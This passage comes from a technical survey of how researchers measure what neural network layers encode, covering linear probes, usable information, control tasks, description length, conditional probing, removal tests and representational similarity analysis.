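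Other studies summarise the profile differently. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) subtracts each layer's accuracy from the next layer's and treats the difference as that layer's contribution. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) computes a center of mass, the average layer number weighted by accuracy. Accuracy from guessing also counts as weight, which can pull the center of mass toward the middle and hide large differences between layers. Suppose accuracy in a ten-layer network is 50%, which is chance, in the first five layers and 100% in the last five. On a scale from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last, the center of mass is 0.59, compared with 0.5 for a flat profile. Subtracting chance first gives 0.78.

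### Linear readout often improves with depth

By the data processing inequality, no layer can hold more information about the label than the layer before it, yet an image classifier's layers are meant to make the label easier to predict. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes because of this puzzle.

Alain and Bengio first probed a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. The probes' test error fell at nearly every step from input to output. But it also fell when the network's weights were still random, from 8% at the input to 2% at later layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. Probe accuracy that rises with depth is therefore not in itself evidence that a network has learned anything.

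Their larger test used ResNet-50, trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. The probes' error on validation images was 0.99 at the input, 0.94 after the first residual block, 0.76 after the seventh, 0.51 after the thirteenth and 0.31 after the sixteenth and last. The error rose only once, by 0.01 at the eighth block, where the image grid shrinks. The error also fell almost without interruption in a third network, Inception v3.

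Some of this improvement may come from how they reduced the data. A layer in an image network can have hundreds of thousands of activations, too many for a practical probe, so for ResNet-50 they pooled each channel over the whole image. This left 256 numbers per image after the first block and 2,048 after the last. It probably handicaps early layers, where much of the information is in the spatial arrangement, which pooling discards. If they pooled the input in the same way, its probe received only three numbers, one for each color. For Inception v3 they gave every probe 1,000 randomly chosen activations, about a quarter of some layers and a tiny fraction of others. They acknowledge finding no simple fair solution.

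Still, the regularity surprised them, since training directly pushes only the last layer to be linearly separable. They concluded that networks should be understood in terms of how convenient their representations are to compute with, rather than how much information they contain in the information-theoretic sense.

Later work suggests that the steady rise holds mainly when the probe's labels are the ones the network was trained on. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained more than 144,000 linear probes on 15 vision models and nine language models pretrained for general use. When the probing images differed a lot from the pretraining images, accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer. After they finetuned a model on the probing task, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer.

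In the language models, the best representations for text classification usually came from 50% to 70% of the way through the network, much as Skean and colleagues had found. The choice of which vector to probe within a layer mattered at least as much as depth. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, probes on the residual stream reached 57.6% accuracy at the end of the network and 58.3% at 60% depth. At 60% depth, probes on the normalised vector entering the feed-forward component reached 61.1%.

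Scores do not always have a single peak across layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scores on several kinds of semantic task rise from the early to the middle layers, then fall, and recover near the top.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave the idea behind probing a formal definition. It starts from a *predictive family* V, the set of predictors that someone is allowed to use, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about a label Y, given a layer's output T, is the lowest average loss that any member of the family can reach:

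H_V(Y|T) = min over f in V of E[−log f(Y|T)]

Here f(Y|T) is the probability that the predictor f gives to the correct label. Writing ∅ for no input at all, H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest loss that a member of the family can reach without seeing the representation. Usable information, which Xu and colleagues call V-information, is the difference:

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|T)

Every predictor in the family V must have a counterpart that ignores its input, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. Linear probes meet this requirement because their weights can be zero. Usable information is zero when T and Y are independent. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If V consists of linear predictors of a numerical Y, with errors modelled as Gaussian and of fixed size, it equals the amount of variance explained, or R² times the total variance.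 A classifier's cross-entropy and a regression's R² are therefore versions of the same quantity.

The data processing inequality does not hold for usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so the encrypted text and the plain text have the same mutual information with any label. But a language-processing program can predict almost nothing from the encrypted text, so decrypting it raises the usable information from about zero. Each layer of a network may likewise do some of the computation that the probe cannot.

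The definition also provides a way to measure what a deep layer adds to an early one. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a method that Hewitt and colleagues proposed in 2021. Let B be a model's word embeddings and T a deeper layer. One probe is trained on B alone and another on B and T side by side, and the drop in loss is the usable information that T adds:

I_V(T→Y|B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,T)

Comparing a probe on T with a separate probe on B can understate what the deeper layer T adds, because T may have gained information from context while losing some about the word's identity. When a single probe was given both T and B, deeper layers added more than the separate comparisons had suggested.

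### The exclusive-or example in bits

The two fair coin tosses *x* and *y* from earlier show how usable information can rise while mutual information stays the same. The label Y is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if the tosses differ and 0 if they match. One layer outputs (*x*, *y*), and the next outputs (*x*, *y*, *xy*). Both layers have 1 bit of mutual information with the label, as calculated earlier.

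A logistic probe, the two-class version of the linear probe above, computes a score *s* from its inputs and predicts a difference with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). On the first layer the score has the form

s = w₁x + w₂y + b

With all weights at zero, the probe gives every case a probability of ½, and its loss is 1 bit. This prediction is ½ too high for the two matching pairs and ½ too low for the two differing pairs. These errors cancel over all four cases, over the two cases with *x* = 1, and over the two with *y* = 1, so the slope of the loss is zero with respect to all three weights. Because the loss is convex, 1 bit is its minimum. The best loss without any input is also 1 bit, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

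On the second layer, the probe can use the sum *x* + *y* − 2*xy*, which equals the label. Scaling it up makes the predictions more confident:

| Layer output | Score *s* | Accuracy | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (*x*, *y*) | 0 | 50% | 1 bit |
| (*x*, *y*) | *x* + *y* − 0.5 | 75% | 1.13 bits |
| (*x*, *y*, *xy*) | 2(*x* + *y* − 2*xy*) − 1 | 100% | 0.45 bits |
| (*x*, *y*, *xy*) | 10(*x* + *y* − 2*xy*) − 5 | 100% | 0.01 bits |

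The loss approaches zero as the weights grow, so multiplying the two tosses raises the usable information from 0 bits to 1.

The probe in the second row shows why this example needs cross-entropy. It predicts a difference whenever at least one toss is 1, which is right in three of the four cases. Despite this 75% accuracy, its loss is higher than that of a probe that always answers ½, because it gives the correct answer a very low probability in the fourth case. More generally, accuracy only loosely constrains how many bits a probe achieves. Under a bound in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023), a two-class probe with balanced classes and 75% accuracy achieves less than 0.75 bits, and it may achieve none.

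XOR is hard for a linear probe because a linear score adds up a separate contribution from each unit. As *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) points out, neither bit alone has any information about the label, but the two together give the full bit. A probe with a hidden layer could compute the product itself and would find 1 bit at both layers. The rise from 0 to 1 therefore depends on both the layer and the predictive family.

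### Why a restricted family can be estimated

Restricting the predictors also makes estimation much easier. Suppose that every predictor's log-probability stays between −B and B. Xu and colleagues prove that with N samples, the gap between the true usable information and its estimate from the sample is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, at most

4R + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ) / N)

R is the family's *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well its members can fit noise in a sample of this size. A family that can fit anything can also fit chance patterns in the sample, so its estimates are unreliable. For a suitably limited family, R and the whole bound typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N.

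They work this out for linear predictors of a numerical target. If the representations and targets have length at most 1 and the weights are capped in the same way, there is a 95% probability that the error is at most 0.35 nats for 10,000 samples and 0.035 nats for a million. The formula does not include the number of units in the layer, whereas the error bound for Goldfeld and colleagues' estimator for noisy networks grew exponentially with that number.

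The guarantee has two limitations. Real representations have to be scaled down to fit the length limit, and the cap on the weights may then exclude useful probes. The bound also applies to the best predictor in the family, which may not be the probe that training produced. That gap is an ordinary machine learning problem, with standard remedies such as more data and a held-out test set.

### What probe loss reveals about mutual information

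Probing does keep one link to mutual information. The cross-entropy of any probe q splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(Y|T) + average KL divergence from the true label probabilities to q

The KL divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. The cross-entropy is therefore at least H(Y|T), and subtracting both from the label's entropy gives

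H(Y) − cross-entropy ≤ I(T;Y)

A probe's loss thus gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the layer and the label. Estimates of this bound have sampling error, and the loss has to be measured on held-out data because a probe can memorise its training examples.

The ln N limit on guaranteed lower bounds matters little here, because the mutual information with the label cannot exceed H(Y), which is 2.3 nats for ten equally common classes. This reasoning does not extend to the total information about the input. A layer that keeps only a photograph's class and a layer that keeps every pixel could both reach 2.3 nats of information about the label.

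Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (*Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, 2020) used this difference, with a small neural network as the probe, to follow two properties through a classifier. In their task, which resembles a neuroscience experiment, the input describes a checkerboard of red and green squares and two targets, one red and one green, on randomly assigned sides. The network has to choose the side of the target that matches the board's dominant color. It needs the color to work out the side, but doesn't need to keep the color afterwards.

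The network had the same layer sizes as Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's, but used ReLU. After training, the last layer had 1 bit of usable information about the side and about 0 bits about the color, while earlier layers still had usable color information. With ten colors and ten directions, where the maximum is 3.32 bits, direction information rose with depth as color information fell. This resembles the selective forgetting that the information bottleneck predicts, but measured with a quantity that does vary from layer to layer. However, a lower bound near zero doesn't prove that the color information is gone, because the probe may have failed to decode it.

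Choi and colleagues probed XLS-R, a 24-layer speech model, for which of 76 words a recording contained. A linear probe's estimate of the mutual information peaked in the middle layers. For each layer, they then used all the later layers as the probe, finetuning them together with a linear classifier on top. This always gave a higher estimate than the linear probe, and a probe with one hidden layer fell between the two. The later layers had evidently kept word information that the linear probe could not read out. The linear probe's profile across layers also changed with the task, and its peak faded when they kept only words with more recordings, which left fewer classes.

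Researchers disagree about whether probes should aim for a tight bound on mutual information. If that is the goal, the best probe is the most powerful one. But Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, cite earlier work by Pimentel and others showing that, under mild conditions, a language model's representation of a sentence has exactly the same mutual information with any linguistic property as the sentence itself. A perfect probe would therefore give the same result at every layer, and we would learn nothing about the layers.

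One proposed measure takes the amount of training data into account. It is the drop in a learner's loss from seeing the representation, after the learner has trained on N examples. With unlimited data, it converges to usable information, or to mutual information if the learner's model family includes the true distribution. With few examples, it can be negative. A learner given representations from the language model BERT predicted worse than one using only the label frequencies, because it overfitted the representations' many dimensions. For layer profiles, this suggests using the same number of training examples at every layer and treating comparisons between wide and narrow layers with caution when examples are scarce.

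I think the weak-probe side has the better case when the aim is to find where representations change. 

A powerful probe can undo most of what the layers did, which hides the differences a layer profile is supposed to show. A weak probe preserves those differences, but it measures only usable information, not everything the layer contains.

### Reconstructing a layer's input

A probe can also predict the input itself. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for nine image networks trained on ImageNet, including ResNet-50, VGG16 and AlexNet. A convolutional layer applies the same filters to one small patch of its input at a time. For each layer, they took one patch from each of 40,000 images, computed the layer's output for it, and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from that output. Recoverability is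 the decoder's R² on patches from 8,000 other images:

R² = 1 − (mean squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the patches)

The decoder's target is the layer's input, not the original photograph. An R² of 0.3 at the tenth layer means a linear decoder can recover 30% of the variance in the ninth layer's output. The losses do not add up across layers in any simple way.

Among layers whose filters cover more than one position, R² fell from about 1.0 at the first such layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last in seven of the nine networks. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose at the end, from 0.49 to 0.79. Layers that expand each position into more channels stayed near 1.0 at every depth, so depth itself does not seem to be the main cause of the drop.

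A better predictor of how easily a layer can be inverted was how much it has to compress its input. Spiridonov and colleagues measured this by counting the directions needed to explain 98% of the variance in the input patches and dividing by the number of output channels. Among four ResNet-50 layers with identical shapes, the layer with the lowest ratio (3.5) had the highest R² (0.85). The other three had ratios of 6.8, 6.9 and 7.6, with R² values of 0.52, 0.52 and 0.38 respectively.

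To find out what training contributes, they replaced each layer's weights with random ones and fed the layer the same patches. Averaged over layers, recoverability was lower with the trained weights than with the random ones in 10 of 13 networks (the nine above and four trained on smaller datasets). The differences were mostly small, ranging from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet-18. So most of the fall in recoverability with depth appears to come from the layers' shapes and the patches that reach them, and little from what each layer's own weights learned.

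R² is a form of usable information, and Spiridonov and colleagues checked how well it tracks mutual information in a setting where they could compute both exactly. They encoded black-and-white patches of 3 × 3 pixels, of which there are only 512, and added noise to the output so that the mutual information would depend on the weights. Across encoders, the rank correlation between R² and mutual information was 0.97 when R² was measured with the best possible decoder and 0.85 with a linear one.

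The agreement was weakest in the comparison that matters most for the study, between encoders trained on a classification task and random encoders. The linear decoder picked the encoder with more information in only 67.8% of pairs, against 90.1% for the best possible decoder. In a second test, with Gaussian data modelled on the patches entering ResNet-18's layers, R² and mutual information ranked trained and random filters in opposite orders in 6 of 16 comparisons. R² gives most weight to the directions in which the patches vary most, while mutual information also counts directions with little variation, as long as they stand out from the noise. A trained layer can therefore preserve the largest variations in its input and still carry less information about it than a random layer.

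## Separating what the layer holds from what the probe learns

A probe is itself a trained model, so it can score well for reasons that have little to do with the layer. It may have memorised the answers, or the dataset may be easy to guess. For example, most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. A part-of-speech probe that memorises each word's usual label will therefore do well at any layer where it can identify the word, and its score will show very little about how the layer represents grammar.

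### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, every distinct word gets a random label and keeps it wherever the word occurs. "Cat" might always be a verb and "quickly" always a noun. The labels follow no grammatical pattern, so the probe has to recognise each word and remember its label. The researcher trains identical probes on the real task and the control task, and computes

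selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A high control score is easy to reach. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table that guesses the most common label for unfamiliar words. If 5% of the test words are unfamiliar and this guess is wrong for 80% of them, the table is 96% accurate (1 − 0.05 × 0.8).

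For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as probes with hidden layers, and more selective. For predicting which words in a sentence depend on each other, hidden layers improved accuracy. Redesigning those probes made them more selective but slightly less accurate. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise them, often didn't make them more selective.

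In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech comparison on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. ELMo is an early language model whose layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every context.

| ELMo layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | −2.6 points |
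| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 5.6 points |

Selectivity rises by 8.2 points from layer 0 to layer 1, but more than half of this rise comes from a drop in control accuracy. The probe is the same at both layers, so control accuracy probably drops because individual words are harder to recognise at layer 1.

A representation can help a probe fit even random labels, so control accuracy does not depend on the probe alone. The original reasoning assumes that it does, but then the control score would be the same for every representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes the same objection. Its method reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its part-of-speech accuracy. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite.

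### Which shortcut a control rules out

A control can also show that a dataset's answers are too easy to guess. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained probes with a hidden layer to predict the answers to 12 simple tasks from the activations of six language models. One task was to name an object's usual color. The correct color was among the probe's top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time, which looks like strong evidence that the layers contain the color.

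On the color task, control probes trained on shuffled labels scored 88% to 99%, matching or beating the real probes on all six models. The test objects had not appeared in training, so memorising individual objects could not have helped. The controls scored this high because only a few colors are common. A probe that ignores its input and always guesses the ten most frequent answers is right about 88% of the time. Answers vary more when the task is to name a word's first letter, and there the best real probe for one Gemma model scored 91% and its control only 35%.

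Low selectivity may mean that the probe is using spurious features, as Barez and colleagues suggest, but it can also be harmless when the real task is harder than the control. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, found negative selectivity on two tasks at all 19 training checkpoints of two Pythia language models. The tasks were to predict how far a word is from the word it depends on, and how deep it sits in the sentence's grammatical tree. Both were harder than the control because they require context, while the control labels require only the word's identity, which is easy to read from the residual stream.

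The same study shows the opposite distortion in tasks about the statistics of word sequences. No test sequence appeared in the training data, so the control probe's R² was negative, and subtracting it made selectivity higher than the real probe's score. This makes selectivity a poor way to compare tasks. It is safer for tracking one task during training, and in this study the control scores changed so little that the selectivity curve was often just the real probe's curve shifted up or down.

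A good control preserves any shortcut in the data that a probe could use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would recover the correct answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning did so more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, because a control based on word identity would have missed this problem. All 50 probes at the main layers still beat the position control, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

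### Description length

A probe can reach the same final accuracy on two layers even if it needs far more examples at one of them. Voita and Titov measure this difference by treating probing as data compression. A sender and a receiver both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels. The *description length* is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit all the labels.

One way to compute it is *online coding*:

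1. Divide the labelled examples into blocks, and send the labels of the first block without using the representations. With K classes, this costs log₂ K bits per label.
2. Let both sides train the same probe on that block.
3. Send the next block's labels using the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. Retrain the probe on all the blocks sent so far, and repeat until no labels are left.

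If the first block has t₁ examples, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | representation, earlier blocks)

where the sum runs over all later examples. For example, take 800 examples with two classes and compare two hypothetical layers:

| Block | Cost per label, layer A | Cost per label, layer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 100 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Next 100 | 0.5 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Next 200 | 0.2 bits | 0.6 bits |
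| Last 400 | 0.1 bits | 0.1 bits |
| Total | 230 bits | 350 bits |

Both probes end with the same loss, but layer B needs 120 more bits because its probe learns more slowly.

On ELMo, the online code distinguished the real part-of-speech tags from the control labels much more clearly than accuracy did. Sending the real tags without any representations would take roughly 5 million bits. With layer 0, the real tags took 173,000 bits and the control labels took 302,000. With layer 1, they took 96,000 and 515,000 bits, respectively. The layer 0 probe was more accurate on the control task, but the control labels still took more bits to send, presumably because the probe has to learn them word by word. A second code, which includes the bits needed to describe the probe itself, gave totals 6% to 12% lower and the same ordering.

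*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) notes that an analyst who measures description length still has to choose a family of probes to train, even if the results are less sensitive to the exact choice. Description length also depends on the number of examples, so comparing layers requires the same examples, in the same blocks, at every layer.

### The case for the strongest probe

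All these remedies assume that the probe's own learning distorts the measurement. Pimentel and colleagues reject this assumption. They aim to estimate the mutual information between a representation and a property, and the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. They see no difference between learning a task and finding the information that solves it.

They also object to using control tasks to choose probes. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it one fixed label, which removes the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting. Choosing probes for selectivity then favors those that memorise poorly, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language.

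The theorem mentioned earlier, that a sentence and its representation have the same mutual information with any label, is their own, and it creates a difficulty for this position. The proof assumes that BERT never produces the same vector for words in two different contexts. The sentence S can then in principle be recovered from its representation BERT(S), so for any label Y,

I(Y;S) ≥ I(Y;BERT(S)) ≥ I(Y;S)

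The first step holds because processing cannot add information, and the second because recovering the sentence is also processing, so all three quantities must be equal. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would teach us only about language.

They tested the approach on a multilingual BERT model in 11 languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. The baseline was fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits without any representation, 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 bits with BERT. But BERT left less uncertainty than fastText in only five of the languages. In Turkish it left 0.36 bits, compared with 0.23 for fastText.

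In theory this can't happen, because BERT's vector determines the word and so contains everything fastText provides. But even the best of 50 probes failed to extract all of it, so the strongest available probe still has limits that nobody chose deliberately. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract.

Hewitt and colleagues conclude instead from the same theorem that the goal of probing is not to estimate mutual information. A representation that gave every sentence a unique integer would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT, but would be far less useful. They propose measuring usable information, and treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the layer encodes the property, so that choice needs its own justification.

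*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a criterion for choosing a family of probes. It proves that, under mild conditions, the final-layer representations of two language models with identical outputs differ only by an invertible linear map and a shift. A family of probes should therefore be able to produce the same scores after any such change. Otherwise, a property might seem accessible in one coordinate system and inaccessible in another. Probes that may use only a few units, for example, fail this requirement because a rotation can spread a property across all the units.

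Among probe families with a fixed, finite number of adjustable coefficients, only polynomials up to some chosen degree meet the requirement, and linear probes are the simplest useful case. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although the proof covers only the final layer, and applying it to earlier layers is a further assumption.

A more extreme way to stop a probe from learning the task is to leave it untrained. Chandrasekhar and Melnyk (2026), in *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations*, projected representations onto 256 fixed random directions and tracked how strongly the projections correlated with each input's difficulty for the fully trained network. In a network that estimates surface orientation, the average rank correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.19 during training. Because the directions are fixed, any change in the correlation must come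 from the representation. The method follows one layer over time and does not extend easily to comparisons across layers, because the units of different layers generally do not correspond.

### What a layer adds to an earlier one

Conditional probing measures how much a probe's loss drops when it gets a deeper layer alongside a baseline layer. To show why this is needed, Hewitt and colleagues imagine a representation that encodes part of speech only for words whose part of speech is ambiguous. Few words are, so an ordinary probe would score worse on this representation than on plain word vectors, even though the representation contains exactly the information the word vectors lack.

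For mutual information, conditional probing would give the same result as subtracting separate measurements of the two layers, because the deeper layer already determines the baseline. For usable information the two can differ, as the results for ELMo show:

| Property | Separate probes, layer 1 → 2 | Conditional probing, layer 1 → 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | 0.20 → 0.16 bits | 0.22 → 0.20 bits |
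| Grammatical relation | 0.99 → 0.81 bits | 1.00 → 0.87 bits |
| Named entities | 0.24 → 0.23 bits | 0.25 → 0.24 bits |
| Sentiment | 0.18 → 0.13 bits | 0.17 → 0.13 bits |

When conditional probing uses layer 0, the word embeddings, as its baseline, about half of the apparent loss of part-of-speech information between layers 1 and 2 disappears. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, separate probes showed part-of-speech information fading in the later layers, but conditional probing with the same baseline showed that the part not available in the word embeddings lasted much deeper. The results for named entities and sentiment hardly changed, so the correction matters most for properties that depend heavily on the word itself.

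### Other errors in comparing layers

The same regularisation setting can restrict probes more at some layers than at others. Many linear probes add a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. If activations are ten times larger at one layer, the probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth as large, which makes the penalty 100 times smaller. The same λ therefore restricts the probe much less at that layer.

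Such differences in scale are common. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports activations of up to about 8,000 in the middle layers of one Qwen model, while those in a Llama model stayed around 30 to 40. Rescaling every unit to the same variance, or choosing λ separately for each layer on held-out data, reduces the problem.

Researchers also have to record the same quantity at every layer. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) compared transformers with Mamba, a type of sequence model that doesn't use attention. Mamba's code returns each block's output and the residual stream separately, before adding them, so the residual stream alone is the state from one block earlier. That state differed from the correct one by 31% in the middle of the network and by over 90% at either end.

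Chance can also determine which layer scores best. On a task that required tracking how deeply brackets are nested, all of Jiang's small models reached 100% probe accuracy at two to four neighbouring layers, so the layer picked as best changed from one training run to another. Jiang instead takes the earliest layer whose accuracy is within half a percentage point of the maximum.

Averaging over layers avoids ties but hides how a property is spread across them. A property that a probe picks up half at layer 1 and half at layer 11 has the same average as one it picks up entirely at layer 6. Tenney and colleagues used average layers in a 2019 study, which concluded that BERT's layers follow the order of a traditional language-processing pipeline, from parts of speech through syntax to meaning. As Li and Subramani note, a 2022 re-examination by Niu and colleagues found the pattern more complicated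 than depth alone can explain. The RoBERTa results suggest this may be partly because word identity fades with depth, which would lower the average layer for parts of speech even when the contextual part of that information lasts through many more layers.

### Word identity and grammar in 25 models

In a newer study of such profiles, Li and Subramani probed 25 language models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages. One task was to identify a word's lexeme, such as "walk" for "walked", and the other its inflection, such as past tense.

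In English, linear probes identified the lexeme with 80% to 100% accuracy in early layers, and accuracy fell with depth. The drop was largest in Turkish, from 95% to 25%. Accuracy on inflection stayed near 90% to 100% at all depths in English and was only slightly lower in Turkish. This flat profile fits poorly with the idea that word-level grammar belongs to the early layers.

Selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6 for inflection but near zero for lexemes at every depth. Li and Subramani take this to mean that the high lexeme scores come mostly from surface correlations. A simpler explanation may be that the lexeme task and its control both require the probe to recognise a word form and recall its label, so their scores would be similar even if the layer represented word identity perfectly. The decline in lexeme accuracy is more informative, although Li and Subramani caution that there are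 far more lexemes than inflections and that rare words cause most of the errors.

As in Hewitt and Liang's work, linear probes were more selective than probes with a hidden layer. Probes on the residual stream also beat probes on the attention output, with lexeme accuracy in the middle layers of about 60% to 90%, compared with 20% to 40%.

### What a network could use

None of these controls shows that the network uses what the probe finds. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) get closer by giving their probe the same form as a component of the network. They trained a new attention head to reconstruct each sentence's grammatical tree, because attention heads are the only part of a transformer that combines information from several words.

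An English sentence contains an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree. The new head extracted up to 28.0 of these bits from BERT, at layer 7, but far fewer from an untrained network. None of BERT's existing heads produced attention patterns that closely resembled the trees. BERT's heads could use most of the syntax in their input, but whether they do is still unknown, because the information might, for example, be split among several heads.

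Networks can also use information that probes miss. Nadaf added a vector to the activations of a language model to make it perform a task, such as naming a country's capital. In 10 of 72 combinations of model and task, this worked even though the model's output layer could not decode the correct answer from any intermediate layer. A probe with a hidden layer recovered the answer in five of the ten, and no decoder recovered it in the other five. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that a layer plays no part in a task.

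### Removal tests

The most direct way to find out whether a network needs a property is to remove it from the network's representations. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) did this with BERT, removing properties such as part of speech and measuring the effect on word prediction. How well a probe could decode a property did not correlate with how much the model depended on it.

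A common shortcut is to remove only the direction that a linear probe found. If ŵ is that direction, scaled to length 1, each representation h becomes

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

Jiang argues that removing the direction a probe reads does not test whether the network needs the property, because the property usually remains in the layer. For example, suppose a layer stores a label *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that direction leaves (0, *y*). The old probe fails, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly. The network's performance collapses if its later layers use the first copy and stays the same if they use the second, so neither result shows whether the network needs *y*.

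Experiments support this. Jiang trained small models of five architectures on three tasks: tracking bracket depth, tracking whether a string has had an odd number of 1s so far (parity), and combining permutations of three objects. Jiang then removed one direction and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of 60 cases.

The more thorough method, which Elazar and colleagues also used, is *iterative nullspace projection*. The researcher removes the probe's direction, trains a new probe on the remainder, removes its direction too, and continues until no linear probe does better than chance. They then delete all these directions together while the model runs. Deleting many directions does damage in itself, so Jiang compares the result with deleting equally many random ones. For parity and permutations, the loss of accuracy, as a share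 of the model's advantage over guessing, was:

| What Jiang removed | Loss of accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The probe's direction | 0% to 5% |
| All directions found by repeated probing | 78% to 98% in nine of ten cases |
| The same number of random directions | 0% to 4% |

The models depended heavily on these representations, although removing one direction had made the representations look irrelevant. The exception was Mamba on parity, with an average loss of 46%. In one training run, deleting 23 directions reduced the probe to chance without hurting the model's performance, so the model evidently did not need the linearly readable information at that layer.

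Comparing the method with removing random directions matters most when it has to remove much of the layer. For bracket depth, the probe stayed above chance even after the method removed 100 of 128 directions, and removing 100 random directions made the models' performance fall by 31% to 64%. The contrast was clearer with only 32 directions removed, when the transformer's performance fell by 83% with the method's directions and 4% with random ones.

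Rescaling the units before training the probe can also mislead, because converting the probe's direction back to the original scale gives extra weight to units that barely vary. In a pretrained Mamba model, the resulting direction for parity accounted for no more variance than a random one. Removing it reduced performance by 0.02%, while removing 256 directions reduced it by 89%.

A layer's probe accuracy also doesn't show how much damage removing a direction from that layer will do. In a 12-layer Pythia model finetuned on bracket depth, probe accuracy was highest at the last layer, at 98.8%, but removing a single direction did the most damage four layers earlier, a drop of 30 percentage points. The two peaks were also four layers apart in a 24-layer Mamba model. Since these tests removed one direction at a time, they show how fragile each layer is, not where the model depends on the property.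 Jiang did not run the full method at every layer. Even at a single layer of the pretrained models, removing up to 256 directions reduced the probe to chance accuracy in only 4 of 16 cases.

The full method still removes only what a linear probe can detect, so the property may remain in a nonlinear form. A large drop shows that the model depends on the deleted directions, but it may use them at another layer.

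## Comparing how layers arrange the same inputs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) compare two layers by how each one arranges the same inputs. Unlike probing and removal tests, they don't require the researcher to choose and label a property first, so they can detect changes that nobody thought to probe for. But a single score combines every difference between the layers, including differences that may not matter.

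### Representational similarity analysis

RSA comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, wanted to compare brain recordings with computational models, but a point in a brain scan has no natural counterpart among a model's units. They therefore compared the distances between stimuli instead of the activations themselves. For two layers of a network, the procedure is:

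1. Choose *n* inputs and record each layer's activation matrix.
2. For each layer, compute the distance between every pair of rows. The result is the dissimilarity matrix, an *n* × *n* table with zeros on its diagonal.
3. List the entries above the diagonal, in the same order for both layers. The entries below it are duplicates.
4. Correlate the two lists.

With 1,000 inputs, each list has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 distances, whether the layer has 64 units or 4,096. After step 2, the lists no longer refer to individual units, so layers of different widths can be compared without matching their units. The distances are matched by input pair instead, so the choice of inputs matters. For example, a set of only dog photographs can't show that a layer has begun to separate dogs from cars.

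The analyst also has to choose a distance. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, list three popular ones:

- *Euclidean distance* is the ordinary straight-line distance. It ignores rotations and shifts of the whole cloud of points.
- *Correlation distance* is 1 minus the correlation between two representations across units. It ignores how strongly an input activates the layer overall. Unlike Euclidean distance, it can change when the cloud rotates, because it subtracts each representation's average over units and that average depends on the axes. It can also be large for two representations that are both close to zero and therefore close together.
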